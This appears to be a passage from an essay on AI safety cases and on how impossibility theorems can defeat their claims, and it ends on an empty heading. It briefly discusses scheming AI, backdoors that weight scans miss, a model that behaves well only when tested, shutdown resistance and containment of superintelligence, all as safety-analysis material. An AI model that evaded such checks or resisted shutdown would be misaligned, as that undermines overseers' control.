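# When impossibility theorems about AI undermine a safety case

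## Safety cases and the three ways to defeat one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Whoever decides whether a reactor may start up or an airliner may carry passengers needs to see how the test reports support the claim that the system is safe, and where the reasoning is weak. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for such an explicit argument to the 1970s. AI developers have adopted safety cases much more recently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) describes their spread from the aerospace, nuclear and car industries into the safety policies of the leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

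Google DeepMind, for example, argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Safety engineers call this an inability argument because it rests on the system lacking the capability to do the harm. Six outside reviewers spent three months reviewing the case part-time, and their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), begins with basic complaints. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. A safety case needs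 to state both the setting and the harm to make a definite claim.

### An invented example

Suppose a company that makes industrial batteries wants to give its 300 scientists an AI research assistant. The assistant reads papers, writes analysis code, runs it on the company's servers and drafts reports. The company bought the underlying model from a supplier and then trained it further.

The top claim of its safety case is that letting the research staff use the assistant for the next year poses no unacceptable risk of serious harm. Serious harm here means a death, or a loss above $10 million, from a single incident. Five subclaims support this claim.

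| Name | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verification claim | Whatever input it receives, the assistant never issues a command that destroys restricted data or sends it outside the company | A certificate from a checking program that examined the model |
| Testing claim | The assistant will do nothing seriously harmful in use, and lacks the skill to mount a serious cyberattack | 20,000 trial tasks with no harmful action; failing scores on hacking exercises |
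| Backdoor claim | The model has no backdoor: no hidden behaviour that a special input, the trigger, sets off | A scan of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that found nothing |
| Shutdown claim | Operators can switch the assistant off at any time, and it will not resist | Logs of six shutdown drills |
| Truthfulness claim | Training rewarded the assistant for true answers | Records of training by debate, in which two copies of the model argued opposite sides before a human judge |

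The truthfulness claim belongs in a list about harm because the scientists will act on what the assistant tells them. A wrong answer about when a battery cell overheats could lead to a fire.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using claims-arguments-evidence notation. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence, at the bottom of the tree, is an observation, a measurement or an experiment. Arguments connect the layers, and each one explains why the items below it justify the claim above.

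The argument from the five subclaims to the battery company's top claim works only if the subclaims together cover every way the assistant could do serious harm. Engineers call such a condition a sideclaim and draw it to one side. It is easy to leave out, but without it, all five subclaims could be true while a dishonest employee used the assistant to plan a theft.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say they want each reasoning step in their Assurance 2.0 method to be deductive, so that if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, the claim above them must be true. They think a step that only makes its conclusion likely either contains a mistake or is missing a subclaim.

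They also distinguish two kinds of claim in the use of evidence. A claim about "something measured" reports what happened, here that the assistant took no harmful action in 20,000 trial tasks. A claim about "something useful" states what the company wants to know, which is that the assistant will do nothing seriously harmful when real scientists use it. Inferring the second from the first requires a separate argument, in this case that the trial tasks resemble the real ones.

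### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case, and each of these three targets has its own kind of defeater. The division comes from eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence in a claim by removing the reasons to doubt it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) sets out this method, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) lists a wording convention in which doubts about evidence begin with "but" and doubts about claims or inferences begin with "unless".

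A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, operators can switch the assistant off at any time, *unless* a scheduled job restarts it, as one did four minutes into the third drill.

An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is unreliable. For example, suppose the trial tasks showed no harmful action, but the scoring program counted every crashed run as harmless. The testing claim might still be true, but the company has less reason to believe it.

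With an undercutting defeater the evidence can be perfectly good. The scan ran as it should and found nothing, so the model has no backdoor, *unless* backdoors exist that a scan of this kind would miss. The trouble is in the word "so". A measure of the weight of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and which goes back to Alan Turing's and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, makes this precise. For a claim C and evidence E, the weight is

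log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the scan finds nothing in 99% of clean models and in 10% of models with a backdoor. The ratio is then 9.9, and a clean scan is worth having. Now say that it also finds nothing in 99% of models *with* a backdoor. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the clean scan is worth nothing, even though nobody made a mistake in running it and the model may well be clean.

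Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) count only two kinds of defeater, treating weak evidence as a form of undercutting. Separating the two is more useful for theorems, because a theorem will hardly ever show that one company's test log is wrong. It can rebut a sufficiently sweeping claim, such as "our checking program gives the right answer on every possible model", but more often it undercuts the argument for a claim.

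All three kinds of defeater appear in the review of DeepMind's case. DeepMind had claimed that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, bad code at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, so both are rebutting defeaters. However, the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so the rebuttal depends mostly on CrowdStrike.

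DeepMind also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short analogy with human employees, which undermines the evidence. DeepMind cited two papers for the claim that a scheming AI would need at least basic awareness of its own situation. The reviewers raised an undercutting defeater here, because they accepted the papers but thought they supported a weaker claim, that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

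### What has to happen to a defeater

In Assurance 2.0, attaching a defeater to a claim changes the claim's status to "unsupported", and that status passes up the tree to the top claim. An unsupported top claim means that the company has no finished argument that the assistant is safe, though the assistant may be entirely safe. The top claim becomes supported again only when someone has dealt with every defeater.

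The company can refute the defeater. If only 12 of the 20,000 trial runs crashed, and an engineer read all 12 and found nothing harmful, the doubt about the scoring program was unfounded. If the defeater is correct, the company can change the argument or the system, for example by deleting the scheduled job and repeating the drills. It can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt, a weakness that it openly acknowledges but has not removed.

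*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), the most recent statement of the rule, requires that each defeater be defeated or accepted as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. To accept a doubt, the company must show that the chance of being wrong about it, combined with the worst that could follow, is below its threshold for concern. Small doubts also add up, and Bloomfield and Rushby remark that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be tolerable where a hundred would not.

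That is hard to show when nobody knows how likely the bad outcome is. Barrett and colleagues had this problem with a safety case about cyberattacks. They wanted to treat slow detection of new kinds of attack as a residual doubt, but found that Assurance 2.0 offers no method for estimating the risk, and could not see how anyone would estimate it for attacks that nobody has yet imagined. The battery company has a similar problem with its scan, because a proof that some backdoors escape the scan doesn't show how many suppliers plant them.

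How much a defeater matters also depends on what else the case rests on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example that takes over parts of DeepMind's inability argument and adds oversight and other safeguards around the model. Many of the defeaters listed there would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone. They do less damage to the combined case, since it does not depend on the model being incapable. (Methods for ranking and recording defeaters come later.)

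### Why a theorem can be a good defeater and a useless premise

An impossibility result is a theorem that no method of a stated kind achieves a stated goal for every case in a stated class, under stated assumptions. For example, no lossless compressor, meaning one that lets the original file be recovered exactly, can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, counting the empty file. A compressor that shortened every n-bit file would therefore turn at least two of them into the same short file, and nobody could tell which original to restore.

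People still compress files every day because the files they keep are full of repetition. The theorem undermines a storage plan that assumes every possible file will shrink, but not one that assumes the company's text logs will shrink by half, as they have for years.

Researchers who want to help write safety cases would mostly like to supply premises, which have to meet a harder standard. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument valid when its parts fit together properly, and sound when its premises are also true of the actual system. For example, a theorem might prove that a perfectly consistent reasoner with unlimited computing power, given the right incentives, never resists being switched off. The battery company could not use this theorem to support its shutdown claim, because its assistant is not perfectly consistent and has limited computing power.

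A theorem might instead show that some of these ideal reasoners pursue their users' goals faithfully and resist being switched off anyway. Suppose the company's argument was "the assistant faithfully pursues its users' goals, so it will not resist shutdown". That argument works only if faithfully pursuing users' goals guarantees that a system will not resist shutdown. The theorem shows that it does not, because one possible counterexample is enough, even if it is nothing like the company's assistant.

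In Assurance 2.0, a defeater can call a claim, or the step leading to it, into question without contradicting the claim (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*).

How much a counterexample damages a safety case depends on how strong the step it targets was meant to be. One counterexample, however strange, is enough to invalidate a deductive step. Barrett and colleagues also allow steps that only make their conclusion credible to some agreed degree, and a single far-fetched case may barely reduce that credibility. Impossibility theorems therefore do the most damage to arguments that aim at certainty.

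Aviation engineers have worked with a negative result of roughly this sort for decades. Critical failures in an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Demonstrating the required rate by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, and even testing a thousand copies in parallel would take more than a century. This undercuts any argument that the aircraft is safe based on test hours alone.

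Regulators certify airliners anyway, and the safety record supports that decision. The calculation applies only when nothing else is known, and engineers know a good deal from designing and checking the software. If they start out 95% confident that it has no critical faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They can also start by seeking assurance for only the first few aircraft over the first few months, then extend it as flying hours accumulate. On that basis, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. Engineers did not refute the original calculation but stopped relying on the inference that it undercuts.

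Accepting defeaters this easily raises an obvious worry. If a theorem about imaginary reasoners can count against a real research assistant, it seems that any theorem could. Someone might cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a famous result about the limits of formal proof, against the shutdown claim, and under the rules above the company's top claim would be unsupported until somebody wrote a reply. That reply could take weeks, even though raising the doubt takes only a sentence. The software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe makes this worse, in a way, because it assumes that a defeater defeats its target if it is true, and a theorem is always true. The only remaining protection is human judgement about whether the theorem is relevant to the case, and a team that has dismissed ten irrelevant theorems may well dismiss an eleventh that matters.

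The worry is a good reason to ask more of the person raising the doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) sets out documentation standards for defeaters, based on a survey of 46 papers and intended partly to prevent frivolous challenges. Under these standards, a defeater should come with a rationale, its assumptions, the component it affects and the conditions in which it applies. The challenge from Gödel's theorem fails because nobody can say which step from the drill logs to the shutdown claim depends on proving anything in a formal system. The statement of a serious impossibility result already includes some of the required information, namely its assumptions and the class of cases it covers. The challenger still has to identify the step in the company's argument that relies on doing what the theorem rules out.

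## How to test whether a theorem reaches a claim

These seven steps are a way to find which part of a safety case, if any, relies on something a theorem rules out.

1. Check that the result is a theorem, with stated assumptions and a proof that holds up.
2. Rewrite it as "no method of kind P achieves goal Q for every system in class S, assuming A". P includes what the method may look at and how much computing it may use.
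3. Rewrite the safety claim just as exactly: this system, in this setting, with this error rate.
4. Compare the two on P, Q, S and A.
5. Name the claim, evidence or inference under attack, and the kind of defeater: rebutting, undermining or undercutting.
6. Look for an escape: a smaller class of systems, a weaker goal, more access to the system, or more computation.
7. Give one of four verdicts.

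The theorem *defeats* a claim or inference that needs exactly what the theorem rules out, if no escape is available. It *narrows* one that fails as written but holds in a weaker form, perhaps for fewer systems or with a higher error rate. It *leaves a residual doubt* if this system could have the failure the theorem describes and the evidence doesn't settle whether it does. Otherwise, the theorem *does not reach* the claim.

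### An equation with no solutions

In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no such procedure exists.

*Undecidability in Number Theory* (Poonen, 2008) opens with three equations that differ only in the number on the right. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 29 is easily solved by 3, 1 and 1. With 30 on the right, nobody knew a solution until 1999, and the one found has numbers of up to ten digits. With 33, the problem was still unsolved when Poonen wrote. Andrew Booker has since found a solution with sixteen-digit numbers (The Aperiodical, 2019).

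Now put 31 on the right. A mathematician claims that this equation has no integer solution, and someone objects that Matiyasevich's theorem makes such a thing impossible to know. The mathematician's proof is short. Every integer has the form 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k − 1. The cube of 3k is a multiple of 9, and

(3k ± 1)³ = 27k³ ± 27k² + 9k ± 1,

so every cube is within 1 of a multiple of 9. Three cubes therefore add up to something within 3 of a multiple of 9. But 31 is 4 more than 27 and 5 less than 36, so no three cubes add up to 31.

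The objection relies on Matiyasevich's result, which is a theorem (step 1) that computer proof checkers have confirmed. The restated result (step 2) is that no algorithm correctly determines, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether the equation has an integer solution. P is broad here, because "algorithm" means any program, running on a computer with unlimited time and memory. The main assumption, A, is that such programs can do everything a mechanical procedure could do. The mathematician's claim (step 3) concerns one equation and allows no error.

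The mismatch is in S (step 4), and it shows up in the quantifiers:

- Theorem: for every algorithm, there is some equation on which it fails.
- Claim: this equation has no integer solution.

Both can be true. In fact, no single equation can be undecidable in this sense. Take one program that always prints "yes" and another that always prints "no". One of them is right about the equation, whether or not anybody knows which. (A related theorem does concern single equations. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, some equation has no solution although the axioms are too weak to prove it. The equation with 31 isn't a troublesome case for ordinary arithmetic, since the proof is a few lines above.)

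The objector has to say what they are attacking (step 5). The only candidate is the inference from the remainders to "no solution". To undercut it, the objector would have to show that a solution could exist even if the remainders are right, and that is impossible. So the mathematician needs no escape (step 6), and the theorem does not reach the claim (step 7).

Remainders are only one way to prove that an equation has no solutions. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (Koymans and Pagano, 2026) explains a much older method called descent. The mathematician shows that any solution in positive integers would produce a smaller one, which would produce a smaller one still. Positive integers can't keep shrinking forever, so there is no solution. Fermat used descent to prove that no two positive fourth powers add up to a fourth power.

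The same theorem does real damage to other claims. Suppose a software firm sells an equation solver.

| Claim or argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The solver gives the right answer for every polynomial equation | Defeats | The theorem rules out exactly this, so it is a rebutting defeater |
| The firm has proved the solver right for equations of degree 1 and 2, so it is right for all equations | Narrows | The conclusion survives for degree 1 and 2 |
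| The solver was right about all 5,000 equations that customers sent last year, so it will be right about next year's | Leaves a residual doubt | A customer might send one on which it fails, and the theorem gives no idea how likely that is |
| x³ + y³ + z³ = 31 has no integer solution, as the remainders show | Does not reach | The proof never used a general procedure |

### Escapes, and what they cost

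The firm can avoid the theorem by restricting the class of equations or by weakening the goal. Poonen reports that algorithms exist for equations in one variable and for equations of degree at most 2. If the goal is only to find a solution when one exists, a program can try all numbers up to 10, then up to 100, and so on, though it will run forever if there is no solution. More access or computation would not help, because the solver already has the whole equation and the theorem already allows unlimited computation.

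Changing the goal or the assumptions is a normal response to an impossibility theorem. Arrow's theorem in economics shows that no method of combining people's rankings into one group ranking meets all of a short list of fairness conditions. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) uses the example of a forest service that wants to combine preferences democratically. Most economics researchers responded to Arrow's theorem by looking for an assumption to drop or a goal to modify, rather than giving up on fair procedures.

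The escape can also lie in an assumption that looked like a technicality. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) describes a theorem that Lynch had proved with two colleagues about sending messages reliably over a network that loses packets. They showed that a limited set of packet labels is not enough, assuming a fixed limit on how many packets a message needs when everything goes well. They thought this assumption was minor and were trying to prove the result without it when other researchers found a method that works with a limited set of labels but has no such limit on packets. The method is useless in practice because each message needs more packets than the last, so the network keeps getting slower. An escape in step 6 therefore has to be one that the company could use in practice.

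Sometimes the comparison in step 4 shows that the theorem concerns a different goal. Bell's theorem in physics limits how quantum measurements can be explained if distant particles cannot influence each other. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015) argues that some theorems of this kind are striking to someone asking how nature works but do not constrain someone building an ordinary machine to reproduce the same statistics.

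### Two opposite mistakes

A proof that no algorithm can decide a whole class of problems doesn't show that a particular part of the class is undecidable, but the two claims are easy to confuse. After reporting Booker's solution, The Aperiodical added that mathematicians had proved the general three-cubes problem undecidable, and cited Poonen's article. The article opens with sums of three cubes, but its theorem covers all polynomial equations together. Poonen points out in another context that part of an undecidable problem may still be decidable. If every number that passes the remainder test turned out to be a sum of three cubes, the test alone would decide the three-cubes problem.

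The battery company's verification certificate covers one model, and whether it is any good depends on how the checking program reached its answer. It would be the same mistake to call the certificate worthless because no program can verify every AI system. Rice's theorem, a broad result about what programs can determine about other programs, often prompts this objection.

It is also a mistake to dismiss a theorem because it only concerns the worst case, since someone may be able to construct that case deliberately. The software firm's real customers may never send the kind of equation on which its solver fails, but a competitor who has the solver's source code can build one. Matiyasevich's proof gives a method for turning any computer program into an equation that has an integer solution exactly if the program halts. The competitor writes a program D that constructs the equation for D itself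 (a standard trick lets a program use its own code), runs the solver on that equation, and then does the opposite of what the solver's answer implies. If the solver returns "solution", D loops forever, so there is no solution. If it returns "no solution", D halts, so there is one. If the solver never returns an answer, it has also failed.

Simple methods also fail on such equations. Poonen describes one that has an integer solution if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is false. Checking remainders will never show that the equation has no solution, whatever number you divide by, but a proof of the hypothesis would.

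Before calling a worst case unrealistic, the company has to ask who chooses the case and what they know about the check. For the backdoor claim, the supplier chose the model's weights, and a dishonest supplier would pick weights that the scan cannot distinguish from clean ones. Theorems about undetectable backdoors describe this situation.

The model itself might also find the worst case. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that a capable system with the wrong aims would search for gaps in its restrictions, and might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Good average performance would then be weak evidence of safety. This is a good argument against assuming that inputs arrive at random, but it doesn't show that the battery company's assistant has such aims or could find the worst-case input. Some proofs, like the one about equations, show how to construct the bad case, but others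 show only that one exists, and an adversary may have no practical way of finding it.

### When the result is not a theorem

Many well-known impossibility results about AI do not pass step 1. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty and mark whether each has a proof. Gödel's, Turing's and Arrow's theorems have proofs. The survey marks as unproven the claims that AI decisions are unexplainable and that interrupting an AI is impossible, the latter because existing results hold only under limited assumptions. It marks the uncontrollability of AI, which is Yampolskiy's own result, as not rigorously proved, and adds that the proof would apply equally to controlling other people and even oneself.

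Yao's paper is a harder test because it looks like mathematics throughout. Yao offers five "pillars of impossibility" and claims that each is enough to show that alignment cannot succeed. The geometric pillar is that, among all possible settings of a neural network's weights, the safe ones have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, as a line takes up no area. Yao says that finding a safe setting would therefore be "like trying to hit an infinitely thin target".

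The proof defines a network's safety margin as the distance from its permitted inputs to the nearest input on which it would act unsafely. A network counts as safe if its margin is at least some number ε. Yao notes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. A network whose margin is above ε therefore stays safe after any small enough change to its weights, so it lies inside a region of safe networks with nonzero volume. Yao's argument requires that an arbitrarily small change can make a safe network unsafe, but this can happen only at the region's edge.

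A network with two adjustable numbers, w and b, is enough to refute the claim:

f(x) = max(0, wx) + b.

Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1 and outputs above 1 are harmful. For every w from 0 to 0.5 and every b from 0 to 0.4, the output is at most 0.9, and only an input of at least 1.2 could cause harm. The margin is therefore at least 0.2, so all these settings are safe with ε = 0.1. They fill a rectangle of area 0.2 in the plane of w and b.

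Yao's own experiment also suggests that the set of safe policies does not have measure zero. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (simple rules for turning inputs into outputs), 186, or 0.372%, had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. Yao presents this as support for measure zero, but a random sample has zero probability of hitting a set of measure zero even once.

A further theorem is meant to extend the result from perfect safety to every positive error tolerance. That cannot be right, because at a tolerance of 100% every policy counts as safe. The proof treats the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true.

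Even if the safe settings did have measure zero, training could still reach them. An infinitely thin wall across a room has no volume, but any path from one side to the other must cross it. Yao therefore assumes that the safe set is thinner still, like a wire hanging in the room, which a path drawn at random would almost certainly miss.

But the standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces a measured error, so training does not follow a path drawn at random. Suppose there are two weights, u and v, and the error is u² + v², which is zero only at (0, 0), a target with no area. One step of gradient descent with step size ½ replaces u with u − ½·2u = 0 and does the same to v, so it reaches (0, 0) from every starting point.

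Yao fills the gap by assuming, as an axiom, that almost every training path that starts outside the safe set never enters it. The paper acknowledges that the theorem depends on this axiom, but the axiom is what needed proving. Yao also mentions that a formal verification in Lean, a program that checks proofs, was in progress. Even if Lean confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms, that would not show whether training reaches safe networks.

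Another of Yao's results shows that safe behaviours are a vanishingly small fraction of all behaviours, but it assumes that only one behaviour is safe. That assumption doesn't fit the battery company's assistant, which could write a safe report in a great many ways. Lynch warns that an impossibility result may hold for trivial reasons if the problem statement is too strong.

Yao's claim about checking a network rests on a real theorem. Confirming that a policy is safe on every possible m-bit input is as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true for all values of its m variables, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all formulas. The claim passes step 1 but has a problem at step 4, because the proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, which don't allow even one bad input. Yao applies it to a tolerance of one in a billion for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion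 is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, which means at most about 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For larger systems, the proof doesn't cover that tolerance. The theorem can still count against a claim of safety on every input, such as the one in the battery company's certificate.

### Are these theorems too general to be useful?

People who want to prove AI systems safe have complained that the existing theorems give them little guidance. *Searching for Impossibility Results or No-Go Theorems for provable safety*, a question on an online forum, came from someone who had Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey but found many of its results too general. Knowing that nobody can verify all mathematical proofs is little help in working out which restricted systems someone could verify. One person replied that the field has not yet formalised what it needs to prove, so the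 theorems may have little connection with the real world.

Lynch had faced a similar question after counting over a hundred impossibility proofs about networks of computers. Lynch observed that engineers usually keep trying after someone has proved their goal impossible, and attributed this to flexible goals rather than stubbornness. They may settle for a system that works with high enough probability, and because of the theorem they have to state more exactly what that system does. A theorem can also lead to new methods, as when researchers designed algorithms that make random choices to get around limits on deterministic algorithms.

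Brcic and Yampolskiy reach a similar view about AI. They think the theorems rule out 100% guarantees of safety but leave probabilistic ones attainable. Ruling out all 100% guarantees is too sweeping if it covers precise mathematical claims about one program, because such a claim can have a complete proof, as the equation with 31 does. It is more plausible for a machine's behaviour in the physical world, where, as they note, nobody knows the axioms.

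Lynch's reply is convincing about what general theorems are good for, but it answers only part of the complaint. A theorem can force the battery company to replace "whatever input it receives" with something more modest without helping it choose the replacement. To choose one, the company needs results about narrower classes, ideally ones that show what is achievable as well as what is not. Nayebi (2025) attempts this in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, which gives upper and lower bounds on how the computation needed to align AI agents with people depends on the number of agents and objectives. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of this line of work, covers what makes alignment hard in principle and which safety targets remain tractable.

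## Claims that the system has been verified: undecidability and computational hardness

The battery company has a certificate that its assistant never destroys restricted data or sends it outside the company, whatever input the assistant receives. Researchers have published several versions of the objection from Rice's theorem, some about AI far more capable than a research assistant. All these versions depend on what the theorem rules out.

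### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

The proof uses the same trick as the competitor's attack on the equation solver. If a program H could always predict whether a program halts, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

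In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how the code works. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that if a property is semantic and non-trivial, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

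"Never outputs a command that leaks restricted data" is a property of this kind. The proof shows that anyone who could always detect leaks could also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program SAFE correctly determines, for every program, whether it is free of leaks.
2. Take any program M and any input w. The question is whether M halts on w.
3. Write a new program N. Whatever input N receives, it first runs M on w and discards the output. If that run finishes, N outputs a command that emails the restricted data to a stranger.
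4. If M halts on w, N leaks. If M runs forever on w, N never reaches the email command, so it never leaks.
5. SAFE's answer about N therefore reveals whether M halts on w. Since M and w could be anything, SAFE would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same construction works for every non-trivial semantic property. If a program that loops forever on every input has the property, N's second stage imitates some program that lacks it, as above. If the looping program lacks the property, the second stage imitates some program that has it.

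Rice's theorem allows a verifier that makes only one kind of mistake. For example, a checker could certify a program only if its code contains no instruction for using the network. This checker is fast, works on every program, and is sound, meaning that it never certifies a program that leaks data over the network. It isn't complete, because it rejects some safe programs, such as one that uses the network only to download papers. The theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. But a safety case needs one correct certificate for one system, so it doesn't matter how many other safe systems the verifier would reject.

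### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running program R on input D will harm people. A control program would use Harm to block harmful runs and allow the rest. To show that nobody can write Harm, they define a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then does something harmful. This program does harm if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

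This shows only that nobody can predict harm for every program. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way.

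The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge soon argued, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that the argument fails because engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. CSER added that developers could design even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

That reply works for many systems, but the battery company's assistant writes and runs code as part of its job. Even a single program that does this raises infinitely many questions, because each possible request might or might not make it leak data. If the program's memory were unlimited, no algorithm could answer correctly for every request.

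The company can still get its certificate, because Alfonseca and colleagues set a higher standard than it needs. Their control program must block every harmful run (soundness) and allow every harmless one (completeness). If the company instead runs all the assistant's code on a machine with no network connection, the code cannot send data over the network, and nobody has to predict what it will do. This also blocks plenty of harmless code, such as a script that downloads a paper, but that doesn't make the safety claim false.

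Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different objection to the containment argument. Fox thinks a contained machine must also keep its secrets while computing, for example by not writing them to memory an observer could read. Two programs with identical outputs can differ in this respect, so the property is not semantic and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that the theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable, but suspects it isn't.

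The halting problem shows that at least a simple version of the property is undecidable, even though Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. Given a program M and an input w, let N be a program that runs M on w, with M's working data encoded so that the secret cannot appear by accident, and then writes the secret to memory. N writes the secret exactly if M halts on w. An algorithm that could determine, for every program, whether it ever writes the secret to memory would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

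### Does it help that real computers are finite?

Unlike Turing's programs, a language model has limited time and memory. It reads at most a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), called its context window, and calculates with numbers of limited precision. Producing one token takes a limited number of arithmetic operations, so that calculation always halts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of only 1,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and in principle someone could try them all.

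Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to the model on its own, since exhaustive checking is an algorithm that gives the right answer for every such model. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about any network with an L-bit input. There are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the question is decidable, even though no computer could check them all for a realistic L.

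Melo and colleagues warn that an agent may not be guaranteed to halt. It calls its model repeatedly, feeding the results back in, until the model signals that the task is complete, which may never happen. They suggest adding a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. They also argue that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable.

The general argument depends on the fixed limit. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, runs M on w for n steps, and leaks data if M has halted by then. This program halts on every n, but it is free of leaks if and only if M never halts on w, so no algorithm can determine, for every program like this, whether it is safe. If a counter stops the program after a million steps, whatever n is, safety becomes decidable, because the program can read only a limited amount of input and there are again finitely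 many cases.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers that finiteness doesn't help if a certificate has to cover every possible finite machine. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, a formal language built from expressions such as "and", "not", "for every" and "there exists". Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list all the sentences of this language that are true in every finite structure without also listing some that aren't.

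The proof describes a computation as a grid whose rows are moments in time and whose columns are cells of memory. For any machine M, one can write a sentence that describes a grid whose first row is M's starting state, whose later rows follow M's rules, and in which M eventually halts. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when M halts. The sentence "there is no such grid" is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever.

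If a program could list all such truths, we could find out whether M halts by running M and the listing program side by side. Eventually, either M would halt or the sentence would appear on the list. That would solve the halting problem, so the listing program cannot exist.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore refutes the claim that a verifier can handle every design on every size of computer because each computer is finite, a claim that Rice's theorem might seem not to cover. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply to the battery company's certificate, which covers one model on known servers. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the safety of one fixed finite structure is decidable. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof that one design is safe on computers of every size, since a particular sentence may have a short proof even though no program can list all the true ones. For example, a machine with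 no network connection can't send data over the network, however much memory it has.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers AI systems that rewrite themselves, and applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which is too strong. If a model sits behind a filter that it cannot alter, the system's behaviour can keep changing while every version stays within what the filter allows. The result assumes that the rewriting process can turn some safe system into an unsafe one, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that it may not apply if developers restrict the process. When the battery company retrains its model, it needs either a new certificate or one that covers only the parts that retraining does not change.

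### Why a finite network can still be too hard to check

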